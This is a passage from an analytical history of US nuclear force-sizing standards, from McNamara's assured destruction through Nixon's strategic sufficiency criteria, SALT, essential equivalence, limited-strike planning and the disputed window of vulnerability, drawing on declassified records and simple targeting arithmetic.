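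Leaders also do not necessarily know the figures. When officials briefed Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in 1955 on what hydrogen bombs would do, he did not believe them, and they had to brief him again. If the American secretary of state needed two briefings, it is hard to assume that Soviet leaders could tell an arsenal that would kill 21 per cent of their people from one that would kill 30. The figures also leave out whether Soviet leaders believed an American president would give the order. Elliot Richardson, a senior official under Nixon, saw a "political-psychological" problem in the gap between the ability to kill on that scale and the reluctance to do so. Adding warheads increases the ability without reducing the reluctance.

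This criticism is more damaging than the one about fire, because the limit was supposed to be about fear, but the curve measures only destruction. Most of the evidence suggests that fear levels off early, which would make the right number smaller. Payne's argument that Soviet leaders cared most about their own power and armed forces points the other way. If he is right, planners should have counted command posts and military units. A government can always build more of those, so the limit would lose the stopping point that cities provided.

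### The plan for an actual war

Cities were never the first concern of the people who wrote the war plan. A Joint Staff review of June 1964, which the National Security Archive obtained and published, sets out five options for the president. Two were for striking before an expected Soviet attack and three were for retaliation:

| Option | When | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| I | Before an attack | Nuclear forces |
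| II | Before an attack | Nuclear and other military forces |
| III | Retaliation | Nuclear forces |
| IV | Retaliation | Nuclear and other military forces |
| V | Retaliation | Nuclear and other military forces, cities and industry |

None of the five options matches assured destruction. The only one that includes cities also includes all the other targets. The review called attacks on urban and industrial targets a "secondary concern", and by 1969 planners had assigned 11 per cent of the strategic forces to them. The smallest option available that year, a strike on Soviet nuclear forces, used about 1,750 weapons. McNamara later told a biographer that he and the president could have improvised something smaller, but conceded that he "never did modify" the plan to include realistic alternatives.

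McNamara's defenders have a good answer to part of this. They argue that the standard was for deciding what to buy, and especially what to refuse, so its mismatch with the target list was not an oversight. It worked reasonably well for refusing requests, since the United States stopped adding launchers in 1967.

The answer is weaker as a defence of the limit itself. Nearly nine-tenths of the force was assigned to targets other than cities, and the standard could determine how many weapons were enough only for the cities. The other targets were also used to justify spending, as the history of MIRV showed. No president rewrote the war plan to match assured destruction, which would have been necessary to make it a limit on the whole arsenal.

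The review also describes how the Joint Staff applied McNamara's language to China. The staff thought that a plan that destroyed 70 per cent of Soviet industrial floor space would end the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. For China they first considered killing 30 per cent of the population, or 212 million people. They found that this would take an "exorbitant" effort, because 84 per cent of Chinese lived in the countryside and the returns fell off quickly after the 30 largest cities. They then suggested 30 cities, 30 per cent of the urban population and half of industrial floor space, and concluded that this would also leave China no longer viable. Thirty per cent of the urban population was only about 34 million people, or 5 per cent of all Chinese. The staff apparently set the threshold according to how much destruction was practical.

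### Civilian deaths as the measure

The standard measured destruction in civilian deaths, and many people object to it for that reason alone. The practice predates McNamara. An Air Force study of 1956, which the National Security Archive (2015) published, listed "population" as a target in every city of the Soviet bloc. But a standard stated in deaths encourages planners to treat deaths as the goal. In 1964 the Joint Staff discussed making population loss the "primary yardstick" and giving factories only incidental attention.

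In 1979 Science Applications, a Pentagon contractor, took this logic further in a classified study called *The Feasibility of Population Targeting*, which McKinzie and colleagues quote at length. Soviet plans called for evacuating cities in a crisis, which would reduce the number of people American missiles could kill. The study considered how to find the evacuees and aim weapons at them. It took 60 million casualties as its measure, about a quarter of the Soviet population. Under a standard that required a quarter of the population to die, an evacuation that protected civilians created a shortfall in deaths that had to be made up.

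Later governments moved away from this. Presidents Carter and Reagan both ordered planners to reduce civilian deaths, although Burr could not establish what the planners did in response. In 2013 the Obama administration began to apply the laws of war to nuclear targeting, including the rule that armed forces must distinguish between civilians and military targets. Aiming to kill a fixed share of a population in war is plainly incompatible with that rule. McNamara could reply that he never meant to carry out the threat and that making it prevented war. People who think it wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do will not accept this, whatever the percentage.

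Aiming at military targets does not spare civilians. In the early 1960s the Pentagon estimated that an American strike on military targets alone, with weapons exploding at ground level, would kill 55 million Soviet citizens. This happens to be the number McNamara gave in 1964 for a quarter of the Soviet population. Postol found that, once he included fire, a limited attack on factories might kill two to three times as many people as the government had predicted for an attack meant to kill as many as possible.

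The moral objection to targeting cities does not lead to a smaller arsenal either. McKinzie and colleagues also simulated an attack on Russia's nuclear forces, which took 1,289 warheads, nearly seven times as many as the submarine fired at cities. Between 8 and 12 million people would still die, mostly from fallout. Anyone who accepts the objection rules out the standard that required few warheads, and so needs another reason to limit the arsenal.

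### The case for stating a number

In *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and Smith defended the figures on the grounds that every budget contains a judgment about what is sufficient, and that an explicit judgment is better because other people can argue with it. A general who asks for 10,000 missiles on the strength of his experience gives them nothing to check. McNamara's tables let Kaysen work out in 1963 how unlikely the pessimistic case was.

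This is a strong argument against those who thought McNamara should have relied on military judgment. It is a weaker defence of what he left out, because an explicit total can rest on hidden assumptions. Anybody with the right clearance could dispute the 25 per cent, but very few people knew that the target staff rated buildings by blast alone, and most of the estimates of deaths stayed secret until the 1990s. Even Kaysen accepted the death rates as given.

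Still, the alternative was a set of numbers that nobody outside the target staff could question. Unlike McNamara's percentages, the war plan's 95 per cent rule for the most urgent targets came with no curve or table to justify it. The National Security Archive, which published the review 54 years later, could not establish why the planners thought 95 per cent necessary.

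## What did Nixon's strategic sufficiency require?

Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, replaced McNamara's percentages with a standard his administration called strategic sufficiency, which included no numbers.

### A word for the arms talks

A week after the inauguration, a reporter asked why Nixon and Laird wanted nuclear superiority when both countries could already destroy each other, and how that fitted with Kissinger's talk of "sufficiency". In *The President's News Conference*, Nixon (1969) replied that parity might not keep the peace, because wars usually start when each side thinks it can win, and that superiority might alarm the other side into building faster. He preferred "sufficiency" and described the goal as enough power to defend American interests and keep the commitments his administration thought worthwhile. The amount would therefore depend on American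 foreign policy as well as on the force needed to destroy Soviet cities.

The New York Review of Books pointed out in 1969 that the Eisenhower administration had also used the word "sufficiency", to counter claims of a bomber gap and a missile gap. The magazine's critic found Nixon's version hard to tell from superiority. In April of that year Nixon told reporters that sufficiency was "all that is necessary". A moment later he said he did not want a future president to face a crisis like the one over Cuba from an "inferior position".

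The word "sufficiency" solved a diplomatic problem. Washington was preparing for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders would not accept American superiority in an agreement, and American hawks would attack a president who gave it up. Krepon describes the new term as an answer to both problems in *Sufficiency* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Burr adds in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (2005) that Kissinger wanted the administration's strategy to look innovative and moderate.

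### The review

On his first full day in office, Nixon ordered a study of American military power. The order, the White House's *National Security Study Memorandum 3* (1969), or NSSM 3, gave a steering group until 1 July to compare a wide range of budgets and strategies. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard chaired the group.

On 12 February the staff who wrote the nuclear war plan briefed the National Security Council. According to Poole, they estimated that 58 to 87 per cent of the Soviet population would survive a nuclear war, against 31 to 64 per cent of Americans, because Soviet warheads could deliver more megatons and Americans lived closer together. Nixon called the change since the Cuban missile crisis "astounding". Two days later, at the next meeting, he said American superiority had once given the country "freedom to act", and that this had changed.

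The briefing compared the two countries' losses, but it did not show that Soviet losses would be too small for deterrence. Nixon's advisers were fairly calm about that question. According to Burr, Nixon's staff estimated the same month that, until the early to mid-1970s, American forces could kill 40 per cent of the Soviet population, or 90 million people, even after a Soviet first strike. That was well above the 20 to 25 per cent McNamara had asked for.

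The council met again on 19 February, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*. Deputy Defense Secretary Packard thought the ability to retaliate was "fairly good now" and needed no more offensive weapons. Officials had laid out five options, from "dominance" down to "minor deterrence". Packard called dominance "damn near impossible" because the United States could not destroy Soviet submarines. According to the minutes, minor deterrence was fashionable at MIT and Harvard, but Nixon told the group to leave it out. Nixon had ruled out the smallest force and Packard the largest, so the new standard had to fall somewhere in the wide range between them.

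The Pentagon's systems analysts wrote a pilot study, and the Joint Chiefs complained that its only criterion was assured destruction. By late May Kissinger's staff had drafted a paper with four conditions for sufficiency. At one meeting on the arms talks, Gerard Smith remarked that people seemed to be inventing new criteria, and others denied it, according to a record the National Security Archive has published.

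Kissinger advised Nixon to accept the four conditions because they would give clear guidelines for SALT and for consulting allies, according to a note to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. When the council discussed them on 18 June, Nixon objected. They "add up to massive retaliation, don't they?" he said. "This isn't adequate." Massive retaliation was Eisenhower's policy of threatening to answer aggression with a huge nuclear strike. Nixon asked for further study but approved the conditions six days later.

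### The four criteria

The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969), also known as NSDM 16, is one page long. It told every agency to use these criteria, "pending further studies":

1. The United States must have high confidence that its second strike is enough to deter an all-out surprise attack on its strategic forces.
2. American forces must leave the Soviet Union with no incentive to strike first in a crisis.
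3. The Soviet Union must not be able to do significantly more harm to American people and industry than it would itself suffer.
4. Defences must keep the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low.

The definition covered only nuclear attacks on the United States, so it left open what forces were needed to defend allies. It was also partly circular, because one of its criteria was a second strike "sufficient" to deter. Planners who wanted a number had to find one for each criterion.

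The **retaliation** criterion uses McNamara's measure, the share of Soviet people and industry that a second strike must destroy. Once officials choose that share, the number of warheads that must be delivered stays roughly constant however many missiles the Soviet government builds, although the force needed to deliver them can grow. Retaliation is therefore the only criterion that can have a fixed answer.

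NSDM 16 did not specify the share. Officials evidently had one in mind, because at the June meeting Nixon asked how anyone could talk of a Soviet first strike if the United States could maintain "30% a.d.", meaning assured destruction. Laird replied that the country would have to go on relying on bombers, but he did not dispute that enough weapons would be left. If Nixon's point was sound, the first criterion made most of the others unnecessary.

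One criterion was that the Soviet Union should have no incentive to strike first. One way to measure that incentive is to count the weapons each side would lose by waiting. If the Soviet Union has 1,500 missiles and expects 1,200 to survive an American attack, it has little reason to hurry. If the United States then makes its missiles accurate enough to leave only 300, Soviet leaders who think war is coming have a strong reason to fire first. Because an American improvement can make the criterion harder to meet, the criterion sets an upper limit on some kinds of weapon as well as a lower limit on others.

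The other half of the calculation is what the Soviet Union could destroy by attacking. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* gives a rule of thumb that an attacker would want two warheads for each target, to allow for failures and misses. If both countries have 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, an attacker needs 2,000 warheads and has only half that. If each Soviet missile carried three warheads, the Soviet Union could aim two at every American silo with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. The American force would be the same size, and its submarines could still retaliate, but its land-based missiles would have become worth attacking.

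The essay also describes one way to reach a fixed answer, which the Nixon administration studied in 1969 and 1970. The two countries would agree on equal forces large enough that only cheating on a scale too big to hide could overwhelm them. If each country may have n single-warhead missiles and a cheat can hide h more, the cheat has n + h warheads. It needs 2n to attack, two for each of the other country's missiles, so the agreement is safe as long as n is larger than h. A ceiling of 1,000 is safe if nobody could hide 1,000 missiles, but a ceiling of 50 might be too low, because a country might be able to hide 50. Once each missile carries two or more warheads, an attacker has enough without cheating, and no ceiling on missiles works. A fixed answer therefore required a treaty that limited both countries' warheads, and in 1969 the United States was about to deploy MIRVs, which put several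 warheads on one missile.

**Comparative losses.** This criterion looks easier to measure, since planners had estimates of deaths on both sides. McNamara's figures show why it was so hard to meet. The table takes his staff's estimates of American deaths and works out how many one-megaton warheads the United States would have had to deliver to kill as many Soviet citizens, by interpolating in his 1968 table:

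| Soviet warheads delivered (ten megatons each) | American deaths | American warheads needed to kill the same number | American warheads needed to kill the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 million (42%) | about 650 | about 1,040 |
| 200 | 116 million (55%) | 1,600 | more than 1,600 |
| 400 | 143 million (68%) | more than 1,600 | more than 1,600 |

When the Soviet attack doubles from 100 to 200 warheads, the American reply must grow two and a half times to cause as many deaths. Against larger attacks, it cannot cause as many. About 140 million Soviet citizens lived in towns, so matching 143 million American deaths would have required killing all of them and some villagers too. The United States could not have met this criterion against a large Soviet attack by adding warheads. It would have had to reduce American deaths with defences, shelters or a limit on Soviet missiles.

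The United States fares better on industry in the same tables, since a few hundred American warheads would destroy a larger share of Soviet industry than 800 much bigger Soviet warheads would destroy of American industry. NSDM 16 gave no rule for a war in which one country lost more people and the other more factories, and it did not specify how much more counted as "significantly more".

The Soviet government could also change the result without building weapons. Nixon wanted estimates of strategic strength to include civil defence, and McNamara's staff had found that fallout shelters would lower the Soviet death toll. American analysts' assumptions could change the result too. In a declassified paper on possible arms agreements, published by the National Security Archive, one analyst found that most agreements would weaken the American position if war came, and noted the paradox that the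 analysts had assumed the Soviet Union would build a much more effective force under an agreement than without one.

The United States already failed this criterion for deaths across most of the range in the February briefing when Nixon adopted it. If his officials had treated it as binding, they would have had to request a large programme of defences or shelters, but they did not request one.

**Small attacks and accidents.** If an interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a warhead and the defenders fire two at each, one warhead in 25 gets through on average (0.2 × 0.2). Against ten warheads, the defence needs 20 interceptors and will probably stop them all. Against a hundred, it needs 200, and on average four warheads get through. Whether the damage is "low" depends on how many warheads count as a small attack, and NSDM 16 gave no figure.

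An accidental attack might be limited to one missile, though by the 1970s one missile could carry several warheads. A deliberate small attack had no such limit, because officials had China in mind, and its force would grow. In February Packard told the council that the planned defence would work only against a primitive Chinese missile. Decoys and similar devices would defeat it, and he promised some protection of the whole country only until 1975. The ABM Treaty of 1972 then ruled out a nationwide defence. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford* later still presented the four criteria as current policy.

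### The fifth criterion

At the end of May Lieutenant General F. T. Unger, the Joint Staff's director of plans, proposed a further condition, that the United States should be able to secure a relatively favourable outcome if deterrence failed. He argued that the weapons each country had left were crucial in judging how a war ended, along with deaths and ruined factories. Laird's officials objected that the condition did not describe "a specific capability which can be achieved". The objection was correct, but it applied almost equally to the condition that the Soviet Union have no incentive to strike first.

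The greater difficulty was that two governments cannot both have a relatively favourable outcome, although two with similar forces can both be able to retaliate, and neither need suffer much more than the other. The Soviet Union would hardly sign an arms agreement that required it to come out behind, and Poole gives this as the reason for the rejection. Kissinger had pointed out that the decisions on American forces would be the theoretical basis for SALT, where neither superiority nor relative advantage was realistic.

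The Joint Chiefs thought civilian analysts were wrong to assume that Soviet leaders wanted only what American planners wanted. They believed the Soviet Union was trying to become the stronger power and would settle for nothing less than deterrence and equality. They warned that deterrence might prove "illusory" if the Soviet Union prepared to fight a nuclear war while the United States prepared only to retaliate. They put their criterion into the planning document they sent to Laird in December 1969, proposed it again in June 1970, and kept arguing for relative advantage until 1972. Laird's planners left it out each time. The Chiefs' one success came in June 1971, when the Pentagon's guidance approved war plans that tried to limit damage to the United States but barred the services from buying new forces specifically for that purpose.

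The dispute was more about wording than weapons. Unger told the review group that the Chiefs wanted "present forces appropriately modified", and Packard said the Chiefs and Laird's office had no real differences over strategic forces.

### Enough to prevent coercion

Nixon had objected to massive retaliation because the criteria dealt with all-out war and gave a president little help in anything smaller. He also doubted that American missiles still protected Europe, and in February 1969 he told the council that the nuclear umbrella over NATO was "a lot of crap". Two weeks after Nixon approved the criteria, Kissinger asked the Pentagon, in *U.S. Strategic Capabilities*, what changes to them it should consider.

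In February 1971 Nixon published a broader definition in a chapter of his yearly foreign policy report, *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*. In its narrow military sense, sufficiency meant enough force to inflict a level of damage that would deter an attack, which is close to the first criterion. In its broader political sense, it meant forces adequate to prevent anyone from coercing the United States and its allies. Nixon wrote that planning could not rest solely on a "theoretical" capacity to cause casualties, and that a president needed responses other than the mass killing of civilians. He added that the Soviet Union must have no reasonable grounds to think that American forces were meant for a disarming attack.

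These aims are in tension. Accurate missiles that could destroy Soviet silos would give a president targets other than cities and might make allies feel safer, but a Soviet planner would expect to see such missiles before a disarming attack. Nixon's definition therefore implied both a minimum and a maximum for the force but specified neither.

Nobody could measure the political meaning of sufficiency, because it depends on what governments believe about one another. Counting weapons was the obvious substitute, but the result depended on which weapons were counted. Time's *Nixon's World* reported that the Soviet Union had 1,440 ICBMs to the American 1,054, while the United States had 656 submarine missiles to the Soviet 350. The Soviet lead was 37 per cent in ICBMs but about 5 per cent when submarine missiles were included, and the United States was ahead in bombers. Nixon wrote that small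 numerical advantages now had "little military relevance" and that an attempt to gain large ones would be pointless because the other side would match it, but he did not say how big an advantage had to be to count as large.

### A good word to use in a speech

Packard, who had led the review, made the most quoted comment on the standard. When a reporter reminded him that Nixon had spoken of sufficiency and asked what it meant, he answered that it was "a good word to use in a speech" and that otherwise "it doesn't mean a God-damned thing". Lang (1969), a mathematician, wrote to The New York Review of Books about the story, which he had found on the front page of the International Herald Tribune of 18 June, the day of the council meeting. Packard was therefore speaking before Nixon had approved any definition, though Packard had spent months on the study behind it.

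Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs reaches a similar conclusion. He asks how a force built for sufficiency would differ from one built for assured destruction. Because NSDM 16 did not specify what percentage of the population or industry the force should be able to destroy, he looks at the weapons instead. The Nixon administration continued Johnson's programmes without significant change, and the war plan stayed basically the same, so Poole reasons that the strategy "cannot have been very different".

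Sufficiency fails that test, which is a good way to judge whether a standard determines the size of a force. The test is less useful for judging what the administration wanted from the word, which was a position it could defend both in SALT and in Congress. Vagueness helped, because Soviet negotiators could accept that each country should have enough, and senators who wanted superiority could hope that "enough" meant more than the Soviet Union had.

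There is also a nonpolitical case for a loose standard. Kissinger told the council in February 1969 that nobody can prove why something is not happening, and that what the other side thinks matters as much for deterrence as what Americans think. No calculation of destruction could show why the Soviet Union had not attacked or what its leaders thought. On this view, stating the standard in words is more honest about how little anyone knew than using McNamara's percentages.

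Nixon's 1971 report adds that new technology can shift the balance even when the number of weapons stays the same. A fixed number can go out of date without anyone noticing, whereas criteria such as "no incentive to strike first" force planners to keep looking at both countries' forces. The criteria also drew attention to the danger that improving American weapons could make war more likely, which McNamara's test did not cover.

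But a standard needs to give officials grounds for refusing some programmes. McNamara could turn down the Air Force by pointing to the flat of the curve, where more weapons would add little destruction. Under sufficiency, officials could refuse a programme only if it was plainly meant to win superiority. The administration did refuse the Joint Chiefs on those grounds for four years, but it had little basis for refusing anything else, and Krepon concludes that the standard was no barrier to modernising the force. As proof of restraint, Nixon said he had not increased the number of missiles and bombers. In the same passage he listed MIRV, which was multiplying the number of warheads on those missiles, among the measures that protected the American ability to retaliate.

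In his 1972 report, Nixon moved closer to a numerical standard. He wrote that American programmes did not need to respond to "minor quantitative imbalances", but that the United States could not permit the Soviet Union "a significant numerical advantage" in its forces overall. Planners could check this standard by counting weapons, which they could not do for the prevention of coercion. But the size of a sufficient American force now depended openly on how many weapons the Soviet Union built.

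## Why did neither limit last?

In February 1972 Nixon ruled out allowing the Soviet Union a significant numerical advantage, but in May he signed an agreement that allowed one, at least in missile launchers. By 1981 American officials were judging their forces mainly by comparing them with Soviet ones.

### Unequal totals

The Interim Agreement, the part of SALT that dealt with offensive weapons, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Neither country could start building new fixed ICBM launchers, according to the text reprinted by the National Academies, but each could add some submarine missiles by retiring older launchers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

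| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656, rising to 710 at most | 740, rising to 950 at most |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |

(The Soviet figures include launchers under construction.)

The Soviet Union had 38 per cent more launchers. The agreement did not cover bombers, in which the United States was ahead, or MIRVs, which gave the United States far more warheads. It also did not require the United States to give up anything it had planned to build. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of talking points for defending the deal, noted that the government had not intended to add land-based missiles and that its next submarine missile was years away.

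By the standards of the 1960s the agreement was good. American forces could destroy as many Soviet cities as before, and the ABM Treaty, signed with it, removed the defence that McNamara's planners had feared most. But Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who supported large defence budgets, objected to the unequal numbers. Congress approved the agreement in *Public Law 92-448* (1972) and attached his amendment asking the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in any future treaty. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*, the White House did not fight this rebuke because losing would have been more humiliating. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, so Nixon also let Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks.

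The next round therefore began from equal totals. OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a Pentagon history, describes three options for the common ceiling on missiles and bombers: the American level of 2,200, the Soviet level of 2,500, or a reduction to about 1,500. Kissinger expected the Soviet level to be the easiest to negotiate but doubted that Congress would pay to reach it. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Ford and Brezhnev settled on 2,400 each. This gave the United States the right to about 200 more launchers, though nobody had shown that it needed them. The SALT II treaty of 1979 lowered the ceiling to 2,250. Congress had insisted on equal limits but had not funded enough forces to reach them, and the United States then had 2,060 missiles and bombers in service. Kissinger saw almost no chance of its filling the gap.

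### Essential equivalence

James Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, thought the real danger was throw weight, the weight of warheads and guidance equipment that a missile can carry to its target, which launcher counts didn't measure. By Kissinger's later figures, the Soviet missile force could carry about 6 million pounds in 1972 and would be able to carry 9 million in 1985, against 2.5 million for the American force. A missile with more throw weight can carry more or bigger warheads. Schlesinger feared that once the Soviet Union had MIRVs and better guidance, a couple of hundred of its missiles could destroy the Minuteman force.

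He wanted the two countries to be roughly equal in throw weight and called this essential equivalence. The phrase came to mean, more broadly, that American forces should be, and be seen to be, as strong overall as Soviet forces.

Kissinger wanted to trade a Soviet advantage in total launchers for an American advantage in MIRVed missiles. In March 1974 Brezhnev had seemed willing to accept 1,000 MIRVed missiles to the Americans' 1,100 if he could keep more launchers in total. Kissinger asked for a wider gap. Brezhnev, who apparently also had colleagues who compared missile numbers, replied that if he agreed "I will be destroyed", as Kissinger recalled in Time's *THE DETENTE DILEMMA*, an extract from his memoirs.

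When Kissinger raised the idea again at a Pentagon breakfast that August, Schlesinger told him that MIRVs were "a lot of crap" without accuracy and throw weight. He called Poseidon "not a very good weapon" because its small warheads could not destroy Soviet silos. Poseidon was well suited to assured destruction, but Schlesinger was judging it by whether it could destroy silos, a test that would become harder to pass if the Soviet force grew or was better protected.

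Essential equivalence set no fixed limit on the American force, because the size it required rose and fell with the Soviet force. The two forces were also designed so differently that they could not be equal on every measure. The United States led in warheads and accuracy, and the Soviet Union in launchers and throw weight, so a critic could always find a measure on which his own country was behind.

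### Smaller options

Meanwhile, officials were changing the war plan for a different reason. The smallest attack available to the president used 2,500 warheads, and Nixon and Kissinger did not believe anyone would order such a strike over a crisis in Europe or the Middle East. In 1972, a panel led by John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, began working out smaller attacks, and an interagency group took up the work the following year.

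The U.S. State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* judged the 1969 sufficiency criteria "inadequate or dated". They were vague, they did not cover how weapons should be used or which ones to keep in Europe, and the ABM Treaty had made the one on missile defence meaningless. More seriously, the Soviet Union could now retaliate so powerfully that a threat of massive attack might deter nothing short of a massive attack. Allies were doubting American guarantees as a result.

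The group proposed a range of attacks, from large strikes down to a few weapons used against forces in one region. After a small strike, the president would hold back the rest of the force, leave Soviet leaders and their communications alone, and give them time to reconsider. If the war could not be contained, American forces would attack the government, industry and army that the Soviet Union would need to recover. Even then, the United States would keep some weapons in reserve to prevent coercion after the war.

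In January 1974 Nixon put the policy into effect with National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM 242), which ordered plans for limited strikes. Schlesinger had already described parts of it to reporters, and the press called it the Schlesinger Doctrine.

Supporters of smaller options argued that they were less terrible than the full war plan. In 1968 Schlesinger compared that plan to Russian roulette with all six chambers loaded, and a limited strike to the same game with three. But limited strikes require leaders who can still give orders and talk to each other during a nuclear war. According to a history quoted by Burr, a secret Pentagon study ordered in 1969 found that American command centres could carry out a prepared attack but were not survivable enough for a limited war. Some officials also doubted that anyone could keep such a war limited, but Kissinger dismissed their doubts.

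NSDM 242 did not set a new size for the force. The working group had focused mostly on how to use existing weapons and much less on which new ones to buy. But the plans gave the services more reasons to ask for weapons, including accurate warheads for small strikes on military targets and a reserve that had to survive a major war.

### The window of vulnerability

Paul Nitze pressed the Navy to accept Poseidon in the 1960s and later helped negotiate SALT I. He resigned from the American delegation in protest and became the best-known critic of the talks. In 1976 he argued that planners should compare the throw weight each side would have left after a first exchange.

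The Soviet Union would soon have accurate missiles with up to ten warheads each. It could destroy some 90 per cent of the American ICBM force by aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos. This would take about 2,100 warheads, or 210 missiles, and leave it with about 1,200 missiles. The president would still have submarines and bombers, but the submarine missiles could not destroy silos and the bombers were slow. If he attacked Soviet cities, the remaining Soviet missiles would destroy American cities. He would probably do nothing, and Soviet leaders who expected this would take more risks in Europe or the Middle East, even if they never launched a missile. This period of danger, known as the window of vulnerability, would last until new American missiles arrived in the mid to late 1980s.

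There was no window of vulnerability by McNamara's standard. In 1980 American intelligence estimated that US submarines and bombers alone could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy, well above the half that McNamara had asked for. But Nitze questioned whether a president would dare to retaliate, and no number of surviving warheads aimed at cities would have settled that.

The premise about Soviet missiles was wrong. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) draws on records of missile programmes kept by Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official. American intelligence thought that half the warheads from the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners put this distance, called the circular error probable (CEP), at 350 to 400 metres. The error in war would probably have been larger, since the test flights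 were shorter than the distance to American silos.

A difference of 150 metres matters a great deal. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of success is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). The table assumes that R is 300 metres and that every warhead works:

| CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Chance with two warheads | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
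| 250 metres | 63% | 86% | about 140 |
| 400 metres | 32% | 54% | about 460 |

Podvig's calculation, based on the actual mix of Soviet missiles, shows that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. The Soviet Union decided to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres only in 1983 and did not deploy them until 1988.

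American analysts also overestimated how much blast Soviet silos could withstand. They assumed at least 5,000 pounds per square inch, and sometimes 15,000 or more. The strongest silos were built for 1,500, and about 40 per cent of all Soviet silos for 150 or less. In 1979 about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have survived an American first strike, about 40 per cent fewer than American intelligence believed. By Nitze's measure, the Soviet advantage after an exchange was much smaller than he thought.

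Podvig goes further and argues that the Soviet programme was meant for retaliation. Soviet engineers put more effort into missiles that could be launched after an attack than into accuracy, and they never deployed a guided warhead that would have made the missiles much more precise. The Soviet Union also planned to level off at 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads, while American forecasts went as high as 14,000. His evidence on intentions is weaker than his evidence on accuracy, because a government can want a first-strike force that it cannot yet build. But a planned ceiling is hard to reconcile with the belief that Moscow would never stop building.

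Nitze could not have seen Kataev's papers, but there were reasons for doubt at the time. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs had considered a successful strike on Minuteman "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force, which owned the missiles, thought the danger grossly exaggerated.

### Kissinger's question and his later answer

At a press conference in Moscow in July 1974, a tired Kissinger asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He wanted to know what anyone could do with it when both sides had so many weapons. In March 1976 he still said that the adequacy of American forces "must be judged by our strategic needs, not theirs".

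On 31 July 1979 Henry Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he regretted his 1974 remark questioning the value of strategic superiority, which he said reflected "fatigue and exasperation, not analysis". He criticised assured destruction for turning strategy into "an engineering problem" that ignored the size of the Soviet force and left a president in a crisis with no choice except mass killing or surrender. For twenty-five years, he said, the United States had protected its allies from larger Soviet armies by being able to disarm the Soviet Union or reduce its retaliation to a tolerable level. He argued that nuclear equality would end that protection, even if Soviet leaders never fired a missile.

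Senator Frank Church, the committee's chairman, asked what had changed in three years. Kissinger said that new American weapons were late or cancelled, that the Soviet Union had become more aggressive abroad, and that intelligence analysts now expected Minuteman to become vulnerable about four years sooner than they had previously thought. The last reason rested partly on the accuracy estimates that Podvig found to be wrong.

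Church then pointed out that the Soviet Union had provoked crises over Berlin and Cuba when the United States was far ahead. Kissinger answered that superiority had not prevented these adventures but had prevented their success, and that a government willing to take risks when it was behind would take greater ones once it had caught up. Both readings fit these few crises. The Soviet Union did back down over Cuba, but the United States also had stronger conventional forces nearby, so the case doesn't show how much nuclear numbers mattered.

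Kissinger's two positions are closer than they look. In 1974 he doubted that superiority had any use, and in 1979 he said the arms race would become futile if both countries kept up the balance. He did give up the idea that American needs could be judged without looking at Soviet forces. Krepon, on Arms Control Wonk, thinks he changed his position to suit the times. But the worry about allies went back at least to 1969, when Nixon raised it in the National Security Council.

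### What a stable limit needs

A government can stop adding weapons, and go on stopping while its rival builds, only if four things are true:

1. Returns flatten. Beyond some point, more weapons add little to what the force is for.
2. Officials accept an estimate of the loss that the rival would find unbearable.
3. The rival cannot remove the forces that would inflict that loss, by destroying them or by shooting down their warheads.
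4. Officials, voters and allies accept this measure of strength in place of a comparison with the rival's total.

Without diminishing returns, planners have no natural place to stop. Without an estimate of how much loss would be unbearable, they can see returns diminish but cannot decide how much is enough. If a rival can destroy the forces, every improvement it makes raises what is required. A limit that avoids these three problems will still fail if politicians lose elections by defending it.

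Assured destruction did best on survival. US submarines could carry out the threat on their own throughout the 1970s, and after 1972 the Soviet Union had no large missile defence to stop their warheads. The weakness was that McNamara's staff had wanted land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers each to be able to meet the standard alone, so a threat to the land-based Minuteman missiles looked like a failure even while the other two forces were safe.

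Strategic sufficiency also required a secure second strike, which the submarines provided. It further required that the Soviet Union have no incentive to strike first, which MIRVs had made harder to ensure.

Additional weapons brought diminishing returns against cities but not against missile silos, and NSDM 242 moved the emphasis further towards military targets. Of the criteria for sufficiency, only the one for retaliation was backed by diminishing returns.

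McNamara's estimate of the losses the Soviet Union would find unbearable was the weakest part of his argument, but for a few years nobody with power challenged it. By 1973 the interagency group was writing that no one was even "highly confident" of knowing what would deter Moscow. In 1976 Team B, a panel of outside critics the government had invited to reassess the intelligence, argued that Soviet leaders expected to fight and win a nuclear war. If so, the United States could not rely on any set percentage of losses to deter them.

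Nixon's criteria for strategic sufficiency had never included a number, and by 1979 even people who believed in assured destruction no longer used McNamara's. In January of that year President Carter told Congress that one Poseidon submarine carried enough warheads to destroy every large and medium-sized Soviet city. A submarine with 160 warheads of 40 kilotons has about 19 equivalent megatons, less than a twentieth of the 400 McNamara had wanted to deliver. Carter may well have been right that this was enough to deter, but his remark shows that the standard had become a matter of opinion again.

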